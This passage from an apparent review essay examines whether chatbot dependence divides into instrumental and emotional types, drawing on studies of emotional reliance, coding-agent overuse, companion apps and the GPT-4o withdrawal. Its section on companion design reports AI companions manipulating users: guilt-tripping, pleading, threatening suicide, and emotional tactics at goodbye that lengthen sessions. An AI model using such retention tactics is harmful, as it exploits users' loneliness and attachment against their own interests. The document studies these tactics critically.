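The trial that Sun and colleagues summarised offers a different kind of evidence, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation people had. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of using it (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three types of conversation. Some participants chose their own topics. Others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, or non-personal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

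Participants with personal prompts ended up slightly less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own topics, after accounting for time spent. They should have become the most emotionally dependent if personal talk led to emotional dependence and practical talk to some other kind. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be more emotionally dependent, and this link was stronger for non-personal conversations than for freely chosen ones, so non-personal conversation looked worse for the heaviest users.

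That result should make evaluators hesitate before treating a practical conversation as a sign of low emotional risk, but the evidence is weaker than the random assignment suggests. Fang and colleagues assigned the topics, but participants decided how long to talk, so people already inclined to become dependent may have talked longer. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, far less than Nadia or Piotr. The study had no group without a chatbot, and discussing the history of technology on request is not much like building your own app.

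Fang and colleagues measured "emotional dependence" by whether people felt they needed the chatbot and were distressed to be without it. Piotr would be upset if the service went down halfway through a repair, so he could score high without feeling any affection for it.

From all their results, Fang and colleagues drew up four patterns of interaction:

| Pattern | Typical conversation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
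| Socially vulnerable | Personal, seeking emotional support | Lonelier, less contact with people |
| Technology-dependent | Non-personal, seeking advice and explanations | More emotional dependence and problematic use |
| Dispassionate | Varied and brief, often factual | Less lonely, more contact with people |
| Casual | Brief small talk and light support | Less emotional dependence and problematic use |

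Fang and colleagues built the socially vulnerable and technology-dependent patterns from separate statistical links, and they warn that a pattern's features need not occur together in any individual. The technology-dependent pattern, for instance, combines unemotional conversations with seeing the chatbot as a friend and having used companion chatbots before, features that could easily belong to different people. Nadia resembles the first pattern and Piotr the second, but this doesn't place them in two groups of users, because the patterns don't describe groups.

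*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) classifies people by whether their liking for an AI and their wanting to use it rose or fell over time. It uses the term "decoupled dependency" for wanting the AI more while liking it less. The researchers defined the four groups rather than discovering them in the data, since everyone has to fall into one of the four combinations. Still, their rule highlights a change that could affect either Nadia or Piotr, whatever their original reason for using a chatbot.

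### Whether there is an addiction to classify

Some researchers doubt that there is a chatbot addiction to divide into types. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux argued in 2025 that studies of "ChatGPT addiction" had not shown that people suffer negative consequences or can no longer function normally. Applying the symptoms of drug addiction to chatbot use also risks treating ordinary behaviour as an illness. Billieux had earlier led the gaming study that found achievers and escapers, so he doesn't dismiss problems with technology in general.

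Shen and colleagues reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed is harmful too, and offer their Reddit cases as evidence. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 63 described conflict with other parts of life and 45 described failed attempts to cut down. Vasiliu points to users of the companion app Replika, whose grief and anger when it removed erotic roleplay resembled withdrawal. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites an experiment in Bogotá in which young adults valued AI tools above money under certain conditions.

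The Reddit accounts are good evidence that some people struggle to stop and that their lives suffer for it. They don't show how common this is or whether it is a distinct disorder. The other two findings are weaker evidence, because people also grieve when they lose a friend and regularly give up money for things that do them no harm.

Much of the survey evidence can't resolve the dispute because, as Dagnino and colleagues found, most scales take their criteria from behavioural addictions and so presuppose the answer. They also compared how studies defined the problem with what their questions measured. Seven of the studies defined it as over-reliance on AI for thinking, but only two of those measured that, while three measured addiction or compulsive use. Of six studies that defined it as emotional dependence, only one clearly measured it. An evaluator who relied on the studies' own definitions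 would therefore mistake some differences in labelling for differences between emotional and cognitive dependence.

Yankouskaya and colleagues avoid the language of addiction and argue that dependence on chatbots is something new. They point out that several statements they had to drop resembled symptoms of internet addiction, such as spending longer than intended. A simpler explanation for some of these failures is that people often misread reversed statements, where agreeing means being less dependent. All seven statements that failed the first check were worded this way. The one reversed statement that survived in the UK was also the one that Coşkun Aslan and colleagues had to remove in Turkey.

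Milton and colleagues found another problem with the scales. Young adults who called themselves dependent on AI typically disagreed with statements from existing dependence scales. Most of them strongly disagreed, for example, that they were emotionally dependent. They described dependence as using AI constantly, saving effort and handing over their learning, decisions or emotional difficulties. They used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the other participants, but their sessions were not significantly longer.

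Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't capture dependence as young people experience it. The participants may also have used "dependent" loosely, to mean that they use AI a lot. Both may be true, and neither supports calling them addicts. Most of the scales measure distress and loss of control, which dependence need not involve. Shen, Liu and Yan (2026) make this distinction explicit in *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, a survey of 395 users in China. They found that socially anxious people relied on chatbots more, but they interpret a high score as greater reliance, not as evidence of harm.

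The objection therefore rules out calling most heavy users "addicted" or counting addicts with these questionnaires. It is still worth asking whether users fall into different types, because people can depend on a chatbot in different ways even if none of them is ill.

### Two scores or two boxes

Giving each chatbot user an instrumental score and a relational score describes users better than sorting them into two groups. The two scores have held up in three languages, but nobody has shown that users fall into an instrumental group and a relational one. Studies that looked for groups found two, five or seven, depending on the participants and the questions. The evidence for an emotional group and a competence-seeking group is even weaker, because hardly any studies have measured the wish to feel capable.

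Sorting users into two groups also discards information. If a researcher takes a normally distributed score and labels everyone above the middle "high" and everyone below it "low", the labels preserve only about 64% of the variation in the original score. Two people on either side of the middle can get different labels although they gave nearly the same answers, and someone just above it gets the same label as the most dependent person in the sample.

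Scores can also show how a person's dependence changes. Suppose Nadia, after six months of late-night conversations, starts asking the chatbot which job to apply for and what to say to her landlord. Her relational score stays the same and her instrumental score rises. An evaluator who had to put her in a single category would either leave her in the relational one and miss the change, or move her to the instrumental one and wrongly imply that she no longer wanted company. Dagnino and colleagues describe the opposite change, in which people who start using AI for practical reasons gradually become emotionally involved without noticing.

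However, dependence on chatbots need not be divided into exactly two kinds. The LLM-D12 would miss the woman with the royal families, and the dependency questionnaire used in *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* has three parts: cognitive-behavioural, functional and emotional. An evaluator applying the gaming distinction would also need separate scores for relief from distress and for the wish to feel capable.

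Categories may still be useful if the people in them need different kinds of help. Shen and colleagues found that what people thought had helped them cut down varied by type, and suggest that replacing the chatbot with another activity may work better for roleplayers. If a trial confirmed this, it would be sensible to ask whether someone's use is mainly roleplay before giving advice, even if many roleplayers also had a companion they were fond of.

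## What competence means when the machine does the work

The third premise is that the markers of each kind of user mean the same for chatbots as for games. This is doubtful for competence-driven users. Jonas, the engineering student, could reach the top 1% of players only by getting better at his game, but Piotr's app can improve without Piotr becoming a better programmer.

The contrast has exceptions. Some games reward hours played more than ability, and players can pay someone else to raise their rank. But most players would call such payment cheating, whereas handing over the work is the normal way to use a coding tool.

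### Three reasons that look like competence

People who say a chatbot makes them more capable may want any of three things from it:

- To exercise a skill with its help. A programmer designs an app, gives the chatbot the dull parts and checks what comes back.
- To get results they could not produce themselves. A shopkeeper who can't program asks for a stock-keeping system and has one by lunchtime.
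- To get reassurance about work they could do alone. A nurse who writes perfectly clear emails asks the chatbot to check each one before she sends it.

Exercising a skill is the closest to the gaming case. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers plan the work before an AI agent starts, check everything it produces, and generally enjoy using agents as long as they stay in control. Their use could grow as a competence-seeking player's does, because each success makes a harder project seem possible. However, a player who can't beat an enemy has to improve or give up, while a programmer who gets stuck can hand the hard part to the agent too, so she may spend more hours with the chatbot while practising less.

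Getting results resembles gaming less closely. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), one of the first controlled studies of coding agents, found that agents could complete tasks that people might not have managed, but that users did not always understand what the agents had done. This kind of use grows for as long as the user has ideas. The software-industry publication LeadDev describes Chuck, a security architect who spent almost three decades annoyed by badly designed programs and wishing he had the know-how and time to build better ones. Coding agents removed both obstacles. Someone in his position could work through a long list of projects without ever being held back by his own ability.

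It isn't clear that results of this kind make people feel capable. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, argue that ChatGPT supports the need for competence and can produce flow, a state of absorption in which people lose track of time. But flow depends on a balance between the difficulty of a task and the person's skill, which an agent upsets by doing the task.

In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded the electrical brain activity of 11 people during two 20-minute programming sessions, one with a chat assistant and one with an agent that edited the code itself. One measure compared activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, which researchers use to estimate how strongly a task attracts someone. With the agent, it stayed close to neutral even when people worked on their own projects. This counts against the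 idea that watching an agent succeed is as exciting as succeeding yourself. But only three people provided usable recordings of an agent working on their own project, and a short laboratory session is very different from a night spent on a favourite idea. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 72% said that agents made coding more enjoyable.

Seeking reassurance is closest to emotionally vulnerable play, even when every message concerns work. The nurse feels better when the chatbot approves her email. If she concludes that the email was safe only because she had it checked, she will want to check the next one too, and perhaps ask twice. Her use grows because checking relieves her doubt, and she never learns that her emails were fine without it.

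These differences matter for the few surveys that have asked about competence. The programmer, the shopkeeper and the nurse could all have told Milton and colleagues that they use chatbots "to improve my abilities", but only the programmer resembles a competence-seeking player.

### How delegation could lower confidence

Delegation could also turn a competence-seeker into a different kind of user, one who relies on the chatbot partly out of self-doubt. People gain confidence in a skill mainly by using it successfully. Suppose Piotr used to fix his own errors and now pastes them into the chatbot. After three months he meets one that the chatbot can't fix, and he no longer knows where to start. He feels less able than he used to, so he delegates more.

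Gong and Li (2026), in *The adaptive ecological trap*, propose a loop of this kind for adolescents, in which AI makes up for something missing in a young person's life, the young person's own abilities weaken, and the gap widens. They based it on interviews with 38 Chinese secondary school students, choosing those who already showed signs of dependence. The interviews are useful evidence of how dependent adolescents understand their own history, but they probably left out students who had relied on AI for a term and then stopped.

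*Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?* (Du and Yu, 2026) reports a stronger test. Du and Yu surveyed 387 undergraduates in Chinese language and literature at three universities, four times between February and November 2025. Six questions measured how far students delegated creative writing to AI, and seven measured their confidence that they could write poems, stories and other literary work themselves. The analysis separated each student's usual scores from changes around them, so it could show what happened after a student became less confident than usual. Falcione and Weber could not do this for gaming because they compared adolescents with one another.

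| Change in a student | What followed at the next survey | Standardised effect | Size on the 5-point scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence one point below their usual level | More reliance on AI | −0.276 | 0.24 points higher |
| Reliance one point above their usual level | Less confidence | −0.085 | 0.10 points lower |

The effects are negative because confidence and reliance move in opposite directions. The effect of low confidence on reliance was statistically significant. The effect of reliance on confidence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.072), but the study had only a 53% chance of detecting an effect that small. Du and Yu estimate that a study would need about 700 students for an 80% chance, and they rightly do not conclude that reliance does no damage to confidence.

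Even if both effects are real, they are too weak to produce a runaway loop over these intervals. A student whose confidence fell by one point would rely on AI about 0.24 of a point more at the next survey, and that extra reliance would lower her confidence by only about 0.02 of a point at the survey after that. Individual students had better and worse spells, but average reliance and average confidence barely changed during the year. A slower decline over several years is still possible, as is a steep one in a small minority.

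The study can't rule out a common cause, such as a difficult course that both lowers a student's confidence and leaves less time to write. Still, the students turned to AI after they began to feel less capable, which fits compensation better than competence-seeking. Compensatory internet use theory predicts this pattern, although these students used AI only for academic work.

People can also gain confidence without gaining skill. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which 117 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a human expert, a checklist tool or no support. The ChatGPT group got the highest marks for their essays but showed no matching gain in knowledge. A student in that position might become more confident because of the marks and find out only in an exam that she hadn't learned the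 material. A questionnaire about confidence wouldn't detect this problem.

### Four ways of relying on AI to write

To study how students rely on AI when they write, Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates at an American university and interviewed 14 of them. Hossain scored each student on four types of reliance and assigned them to the type on which they scored highest.

| Type | Students | What the student does | Confidence in writing credited to AI (1 to 7) |
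|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 131 (34%) | Uses AI for a chosen purpose and checks the output | 2.2 |
| Instrumental | 118 (31%) | Uses it for limited jobs, such as rephrasing sentences | 4.5 |
| Dialogic | 116 (30%) | Develops the text with it over several rounds | 4.2 |
| Dependent | 17 (4%) | Hands over whole tasks and changes little | 5.1 |

The last column reports how much students said they used AI to gain confidence. An evaluator could easily misread it as showing that the students who delegate most are the most confident writers, but a good writer who seldom uses AI gets a low score. Hossain points out that all the study's measures of success have this flaw and give higher scores to students who hand more of the work to AI.

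Strategic writers come closest to exercising a skill with help, while Dependent writers come closest to getting results without exercising a skill. But the types describe only who does the thinking, not why a writer hands it over. A student might hand over a whole essay because she is afraid of failing, because the subject bores her or because she has a night shift. None of the four types corresponds to reassurance-seeking.

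The boundaries between the types are also uncertain. Scores for Instrumental and Dialogic reliance correlated at 0.77, and the factor analysis grouped the statements for both into a single set. Only 17 students were in the Dependent group, so any finding about them is tentative, including the link between knowing more about AI and better-controlled use. With each extra point on a seven-point scale of self-rated AI literacy, the odds of being Dependent instead of Strategic fell to about a ninth.

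In the interviews, students described becoming less dependent over several terms. One had noticed that her grades were rising although she "wasn't actually learning anything". Delegation therefore doesn't have to escalate, at least among students who notice that it is harming their learning.

### Coding agents that people struggle to put down

Users of coding agents may be the closest match to the competence-seeking player. The user describes what she wants, and the agent writes the code, runs it and tries to correct its own mistakes. She looks at the result and gives the next instruction. Like a game, this process offers clear goals, quick feedback and always something further to aim for.

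Some experienced programmers say they can't leave coding agents alone. Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (2026) reports that Quentin Rousseau, co-founder of a software company, slept badly for months after he switched to coding agents and eventually needed prescribed medication. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that he had stayed up for 19 hours. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) quotes another developer, Armin Ronacher, on his first months with an agent. He said he did not sleep and spent two months "excessively prompting the thing and wasting tokens", the units of text that AI companies charge for.

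These accounts don't all point to competence. Rousseau compares agents to slot machines, because a prompt sometimes produces working code and sometimes fails badly. If the uncertainty is what holds people's attention, gambling is a better comparison than mastering a game. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on a podcast that he felt "extremely nervous" when he had unused tokens near the end of the month and rushed to use them up so he wouldn't fall behind others. That sounds like the fear of missing out that was so common among players with IGD. O'Reilly's *burnout and cognitive debt*, a commentary on AI and programming, says the work gives a sense of accomplishment "but still leaves you empty".

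Surveys suggest that there are others like these people, but don't establish how many. In its *ai coding addiction report*, Coddy, which runs a website for learning to code, put 41% of the developers it surveyed in a "Hooked" group. These developers agreed with at least three of four signs, which included losing track of time and telling themselves they would run just one more iteration. Anyone absorbed in a good novel could report much the same. Coddy also considers it significant that only 17% would give up AI coding tools for a month, but most office workers would refuse to give up email for that long.

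Other figures from the same survey of 305 developers are more worrying. 43% had carried on coding with AI after work even though they meant to stop, and 32% had put off going to sleep, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI編程工具恐成癮 研究：開發者難下班、逾半憂倦怠* (2026). These behaviours are closer to loss of control and harm, but doing either once or twice is very different from doing it every night for a year.

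Academic evidence is scarcer and mixed. de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software professionals about AI tools in general. Ten questions covered signs of addiction, such as failed attempts to cut down and irritability when the tools were unavailable. On most of them, more than half the participants answered "often" or "very often". Yet when asked to imagine a day at work without AI, 45 said they would be slower or less efficient, 35 said it would make little or no difference, and only a few described an emotional reaction. The study concludes that evidence of addiction is limited.

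The written answers can't support much of that conclusion. People described how losing the tool would affect their tasks at work, and Rousseau might have said that he would just work more slowly. Nobody asked them whether they could stop using the tool late at night. The ratings are no more trustworthy. The researchers did not validate the questionnaire statistically, and a clear majority of respondents also said that they often ignored colleagues or meetings and trusted AI to do their work. That is hard to believe of so many professionals, and some may have agreed with the statements regardless of their content.

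Records of when people work would be better evidence than their memories. LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026) cites research showing a significant rise in code saved outside working hours. But employers could be responsible for some of that rise. According to Axios, companies treat heavy token use as a sign of productivity, so a developer who works until 2 a.m. may be worried about her job. Programmers also worked through the night well before they had agents.

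There is good evidence that some people lose sleep because they keep using coding agents, but little reliable evidence of how many do. The evidence that they keep going because they want to feel capable is weaker still, since it consists mostly of what a few well-known enthusiasts have said about themselves.

### Three hard cases

Ines is a programmer who runs four coding agents in the evenings. When one finishes, she gives it another task. She has slept about five hours a night since January, has twice made serious mistakes at work and has repeatedly promised herself to stop at eleven. She is dependent, has been harmed and seems to have lost control.

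Calling Ines a competence-seeking user helps only if it leads someone to ask what keeps her working. If she enjoys solving design problems, she might be content with one project that ends on a set date. If she keeps checking whether the last attempt worked, stopping the agents from running overnight may help more. If she fears that her colleagues are getting ahead, her manager may be able to help more than she can. She needs more sleep in all three cases, but the gaming label doesn't distinguish between them.

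Owen is a history student who writes good essays. He pastes each sentence into a chatbot and asks whether it is correct, then asks again after changing a comma. An essay that used to take him six hours now takes fourteen, and he has stopped seeing his friends during term. His dependence on the chatbot is harming him, even though his marks are as good as ever. An evaluator who saw only his conversations would find nothing but coursework and might group him with Piotr. The emotional label fits Owen better because he checks his sentences to relieve doubt.

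Checking isn't a problem in itself. Tyler, an engineering student Hossain interviewed, used his own judgement and his textbook to try to disprove AI's claims. Owen can make the judgement himself but relies on the chatbot's instead. If Du and Yu's results apply to him, blocking his access wouldn't make him more confident. Du and Yu recommend giving students early, ungraded chances to finish a draft unaided, followed by feedback on what they did well.

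Farida has a brain injury that affects her memory and planning. Every morning a chatbot turns her appointments, meals and medication into a list of small steps, and throughout the day she asks it what comes next. Before she had it, she often missed meals and needed her sister to ring her several times a day. She is more dependent than Ines or Owen, and as far as anyone can tell she is better off for it.

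The gaming label adds nothing useful in Farida's case and could do harm. On a questionnaire based on gaming disorder, she could truthfully say that she thinks about the chatbot all day, gets anxious when it is unavailable and could not cut down. Each answer would raise her score, even though she is using an aid that works. Hossain notes that AI can also lower barriers for students with disabilities that affect their writing. The risks to Farida come from the service itself, which might fail, change or tell her the wrong time to take a tablet. She needs a backup, such as a printed timetable, rather than a plan to use the chatbot less.

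### Whether overuse for tasks can be a disorder

Some people might argue that Ines can't have a disorder because she uses AI only to get things done. Someone who relies on a tool because it is useful normally stops when the job is finished, and would switch to something else if it worked better. De Souza Santos and colleagues make a similar distinction, defining dependence as motivated by usefulness, convenience and routine, and addiction as motivated by craving, compulsion or managing emotions.

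If that distinction is part of the definition, no evidence could show that use for tasks had become a disorder, because anyone who lost control would count as compulsive and her use would no longer be purely instrumental. The claim would then be true, but it would mean only that heavy use without loss of control is not an addiction, which is just as true of talking to a companion chatbot.

If "instrumental" describes what a person uses the chatbot for, the claim is more interesting but probably false. WHO's definition of gaming disorder doesn't depend on why someone plays, so Jonas could have the disorder without playing to escape anything. By analogy, a person could lose control of her chatbot use and come to harm even if every message she sent was about code.

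Scales can also make the opposite mistake. The Turkish questionnaire in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* has separate parts for excessive reliance on AI for tasks, using it to improve one's mood, and the damage it does to one's life, but all three count towards one addiction score. Farida, or a student who used AI for every assignment, would get a higher total even if her life was going well.

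A convincing case of a purely instrumental disorder would need more than long hours. A clinician would have to confirm that someone had repeatedly failed to stop and had suffered serious impairment for months, and consider other explanations. An employer might demand the hours. ADHD could make it hard to leave any absorbing task, and a person who hardly sleeps and starts one project after another may be having a manic episode. Rousseau's months of poor sleep come closest to such a case in these accounts, but an interview with a journalist can't establish a diagnosis.

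## When the product simulates companionship

Most games offer something other than company, such as a contest or a story, so a player who says she plays to feel less lonely stands out. A companion chatbot is meant to provide company, so a user who gives the same reason is only describing the product's purpose. Applying the emotional markers from gaming to companion chatbots therefore assumes that the markers mean the same thing for both products, which is part of the third premise, and that they describe the user rather than the product, which is the fourth.

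The problem extends beyond companion apps. Before the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, researchers asked 2,028 UK adults whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. A third had. Of those, 68% used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and only 5% used a product made for companionship.

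### When comfort is the normal reason for use

Suppose that one user in five is emotionally vulnerable, both on a general assistant and on a companion app. On the assistant, most people come for help with tasks, so those who come for comfort are unusual. On the companion app, nearly everyone comes for comfort. The figures are invented:

| | General assistant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users who come for comfort | 60% | 95% |
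| Other users who come for comfort | 10% | 90% |
| Comfort-seekers who are vulnerable | 60% | 21% |

An evaluator who learns that someone uses the assistant for comfort can raise her estimate of the chance that he is vulnerable from 20% to 60%. On the companion app, the same fact raises it only from 20% to 21%.

Vulnerable people may be more likely to choose a companion app. If so, the choice of app would be informative, but knowing users' motives would still be little help in identifying the vulnerable people among them. Companion chatbots also attract people who have partners. In the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Some of them may have been lonely in their relationships, but this figure doesn't measure loneliness.

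Researchers who look for warning signs in real conversations face the same difficulty. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion services Character.AI and Replika. They drew up a list of 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, by which they mean reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence. At least one of the 14 appeared in 72 conversations (63%). Some were far more common than others:

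| Behaviour | Conversations (of 114) |
|---|---|
| Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion | 58 |
| Sharing one's private life | 35 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 16 |
| Saying there is no need to talk to others | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 |

The two most common behaviours are close to simply using the product. One person was counted as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion after asking it for a story about its life as a spy. Feeling less alone is also one of the 14 behaviours, although it is much of what these services promise.

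Nguyen and colleagues recorded harm separately and found it in 12 conversations. At least 60 of the 72 conversations with a sign of overreliance showed no harm, and the researchers accept that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm. Transcripts probably miss some harm, since a user may never mention lost sleep or a neglected friend. Many transcripts were also short, and half of the 63 people whose records had usable dates had a history of about two and a half hours or less. Repetition may be a better warning sign than any one behaviour, as five conversations contained 61% of all the messages with a sign of overreliance. However, long conversations would be expected to contain more of these messages simply because they contain more messages overall.

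### Attachment that the product produces

Nadia's imagined chatbot, which tells her each evening that it has missed her, has real counterparts. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One man told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to reassure it. Another participant's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him and wouldn't accept her answer. When a third tried to end the relationship, her companion threatened to kill itself.

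On a questionnaire about dependence, these three people might well agree that they felt needed or found it hard to leave, but in each case the chatbot had brought up the need first. One participant also said that she had to pay for more messages after arguments with her companion used up her free ones.

Chen and Hiniker describe these behaviours as designs that retain users. A sample of sixteen people, some of whom had already posted about their relationships, can't show how common such behaviour is, and the chats alone don't prove that a company intended it. The companion that threatened suicide was playing a mentally ill character from a novel. But the fourth premise fails if the chatbot's behaviour produces the attachment, whether or not anyone intended it.

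Goodbyes are easier to study because a researcher can hold the user constant. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies tried to keep the user through emotional tactics, such as guilt or a hint of something left to tell. The sixth, a wellbeing app, produced no such replies. A user's loneliness could not have prompted the emotional tactics, because the user was a language model.

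They then tested whether such replies work. 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received one of six replies at random. Participants were free to leave immediately.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
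| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A promise of one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity and anger helped to explain why people stayed, but enjoyment and guilt did not. The plea that sounded most emotional was among the least effective. In 250 of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to go, and many were just being polite. An evaluator who saw only that the sessions ran longer might mistake these people for needy users. The experiment doesn't show that anyone became dependent, since it covered one paid session and the largest effect was under a minute and a half.

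Companies can use the same method when someone tries to leave for good. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a University of British Columbia article, quotes a Character.AI message warning people who are deleting their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared".

The best evidence that design creates attachment comes from the British trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned one to each participant. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones made people feel 10 points more understood on a scale from 0 to 100 and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also shifted people's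 view of the AI 14 points away from tool and towards friend, and increased their interest in having an AI companion in future. However, the warm versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional health or social lives.

Participants were randomly assigned to versions, so their earlier loneliness can't explain these differences. The product caused some of what a questionnaire would record as a user's emotional need. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, which the researchers place fairly close to the typical model released in 2025, so testing only companion apps would miss part of the problem.

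Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt closer to companions that remembered small details about them. In the trial, people clearly noticed when the AI had access to earlier conversations, but this made little difference to their attachment. Four weeks of short daily chats may have given the AI too little to remember. The interviewees may also have attributed to memory a closeness that came from warmth, since people in the trial thought that warm versions knew them better even when those versions had no memory of them.

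The six-point effect is much smaller than the gap of about 30 points between participants who chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end of the study and those who didn't. People clearly differed for reasons other than the version they received. The trial therefore refutes the claim that attachment comes only from the user, but it doesn't support the claim that attachment comes only from the product.

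Users also shape the product. According to *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), people with a companion on a general-purpose chatbot instruct it how to behave, and sometimes move it to another service to preserve the relationship. If Nadia had spent a weekend instructing her assistant to miss her, its declarations would be evidence about her. An evaluator would have to know which features she had asked for and which came with the product.

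### Missing a companion

Gaming researchers count irritability or sadness when games are unavailable as withdrawal. The same answer about a companion may describe grief.

When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, users reacted in ways that Vasiliu likens to withdrawal. Vasiliu suggests that the sexual content had strengthened their attachment. A case study summarised in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found that users experienced the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. Lai also describes research by Banks on the closure of another companion app, Soulmate. Some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others mourned it because they felt it could exist only in Soulmate.

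One way to tell grief from withdrawal is to ask what would bring relief. Someone who is irritable without a shooting game might settle for a similar one, but a widow isn't comforted by the chance to meet another man. OpenAI unintentionally ran a rough version of this test in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users. Although they still had a chatbot, and one OpenAI considered better, thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. One user wrote, "I lost Solace today," apparently using a companion's name. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days, though it later announced that developers would lose access in February 2026.

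The protest seems to have combined grief, a rational judgement that the new model was less capable, and other objections, although *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that it was a grief reaction and not such a judgement. Lai coded 1,482 posts from 381 accounts and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for work, while others objected to losing the right to choose. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, one user had cried all morning over a lost bond and another complained that the new version contradicted itself. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme. The largest group, at 30%, combined people's experiences with GPT-4o and their opinions of how the company had behaved.

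Some of those who grieved may also have had withdrawal symptoms, and a preference for one model doesn't rule out dependence, since an addicted smoker may also insist on one brand. People may exaggerate in public posts, too. But if a questionnaire's only question is whether someone felt upset when the chatbot was unavailable, a person who missed a companion, a designer who could no longer work the same way and a customer who felt cheated would all get the same score.

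The escape question changes meaning too. A player who forgets her rent for three hours has turned away from her problem, while Nadia might spend the same three hours telling a chatbot about hers. She could truthfully say both that it takes her mind off things and that it is the only place where she thinks about them. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and colleagues ran five experiments on companion chatbots and found that lonely people felt less lonely after using one. That sounds more like company than escape, at least in the short term. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) quotes a forum user with borderline personality disorder who said that talking to a companion left more energy for talking to human friends.

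Researchers could look for these changes in meaning with the measurement invariance test that Sun and colleagues used to compare countries. They would give the same questions to users of companions and users of plain assistants, and test whether people with equally serious problems answer alike in both groups. Until a scale passes that test, a higher average among companion users may reflect how they interpret the questions as much as how serious their problems are.

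### From tasks to attachment

A label can also be right when an evaluator assigns it and wrong a few months later. Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum on Reddit for people with AI partners. They used a language model to classify its 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. About one post in six said how a relationship had begun:

| How the relationship began | Share of all posts |
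|---|---|
| Without intending it | 10.2% |
| of which, through work or other practical tasks | 6.6% |
| By looking for a companion or emotional help | 6.5% |

About 100 posts therefore described a companion that had started as a practical tool. In them, people reported experiencing the kind of drift that Dagnino and colleagues had described. General-purpose products from OpenAI also came up far more often than apps built for relationships.

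These figures can't show how often it happens, because the forum consists of people who became attached and leaves out the millions who only used a chatbot for tasks such as spreadsheets. Its members also have a reason to present their relationships as accidental. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that members introducing themselves often stress that they never went looking for an AI partner, and that some add that they aren't lonely. A second language model's classifications agreed only moderately with the first's, so the exact percentages are also uncertain.

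Lai's data also suggest that practical and emotional reliance overlap. If mentions of work and attachment were unrelated, about 52 of the 1,482 posts would have mentioned both, but 93 did. That is nearly half of all the posts about relying on the model for work. One creative professional called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business". Part of the overlap may come from longer posts having room for more topics, but these users would be hard to sort into a practical group and an emotional one.

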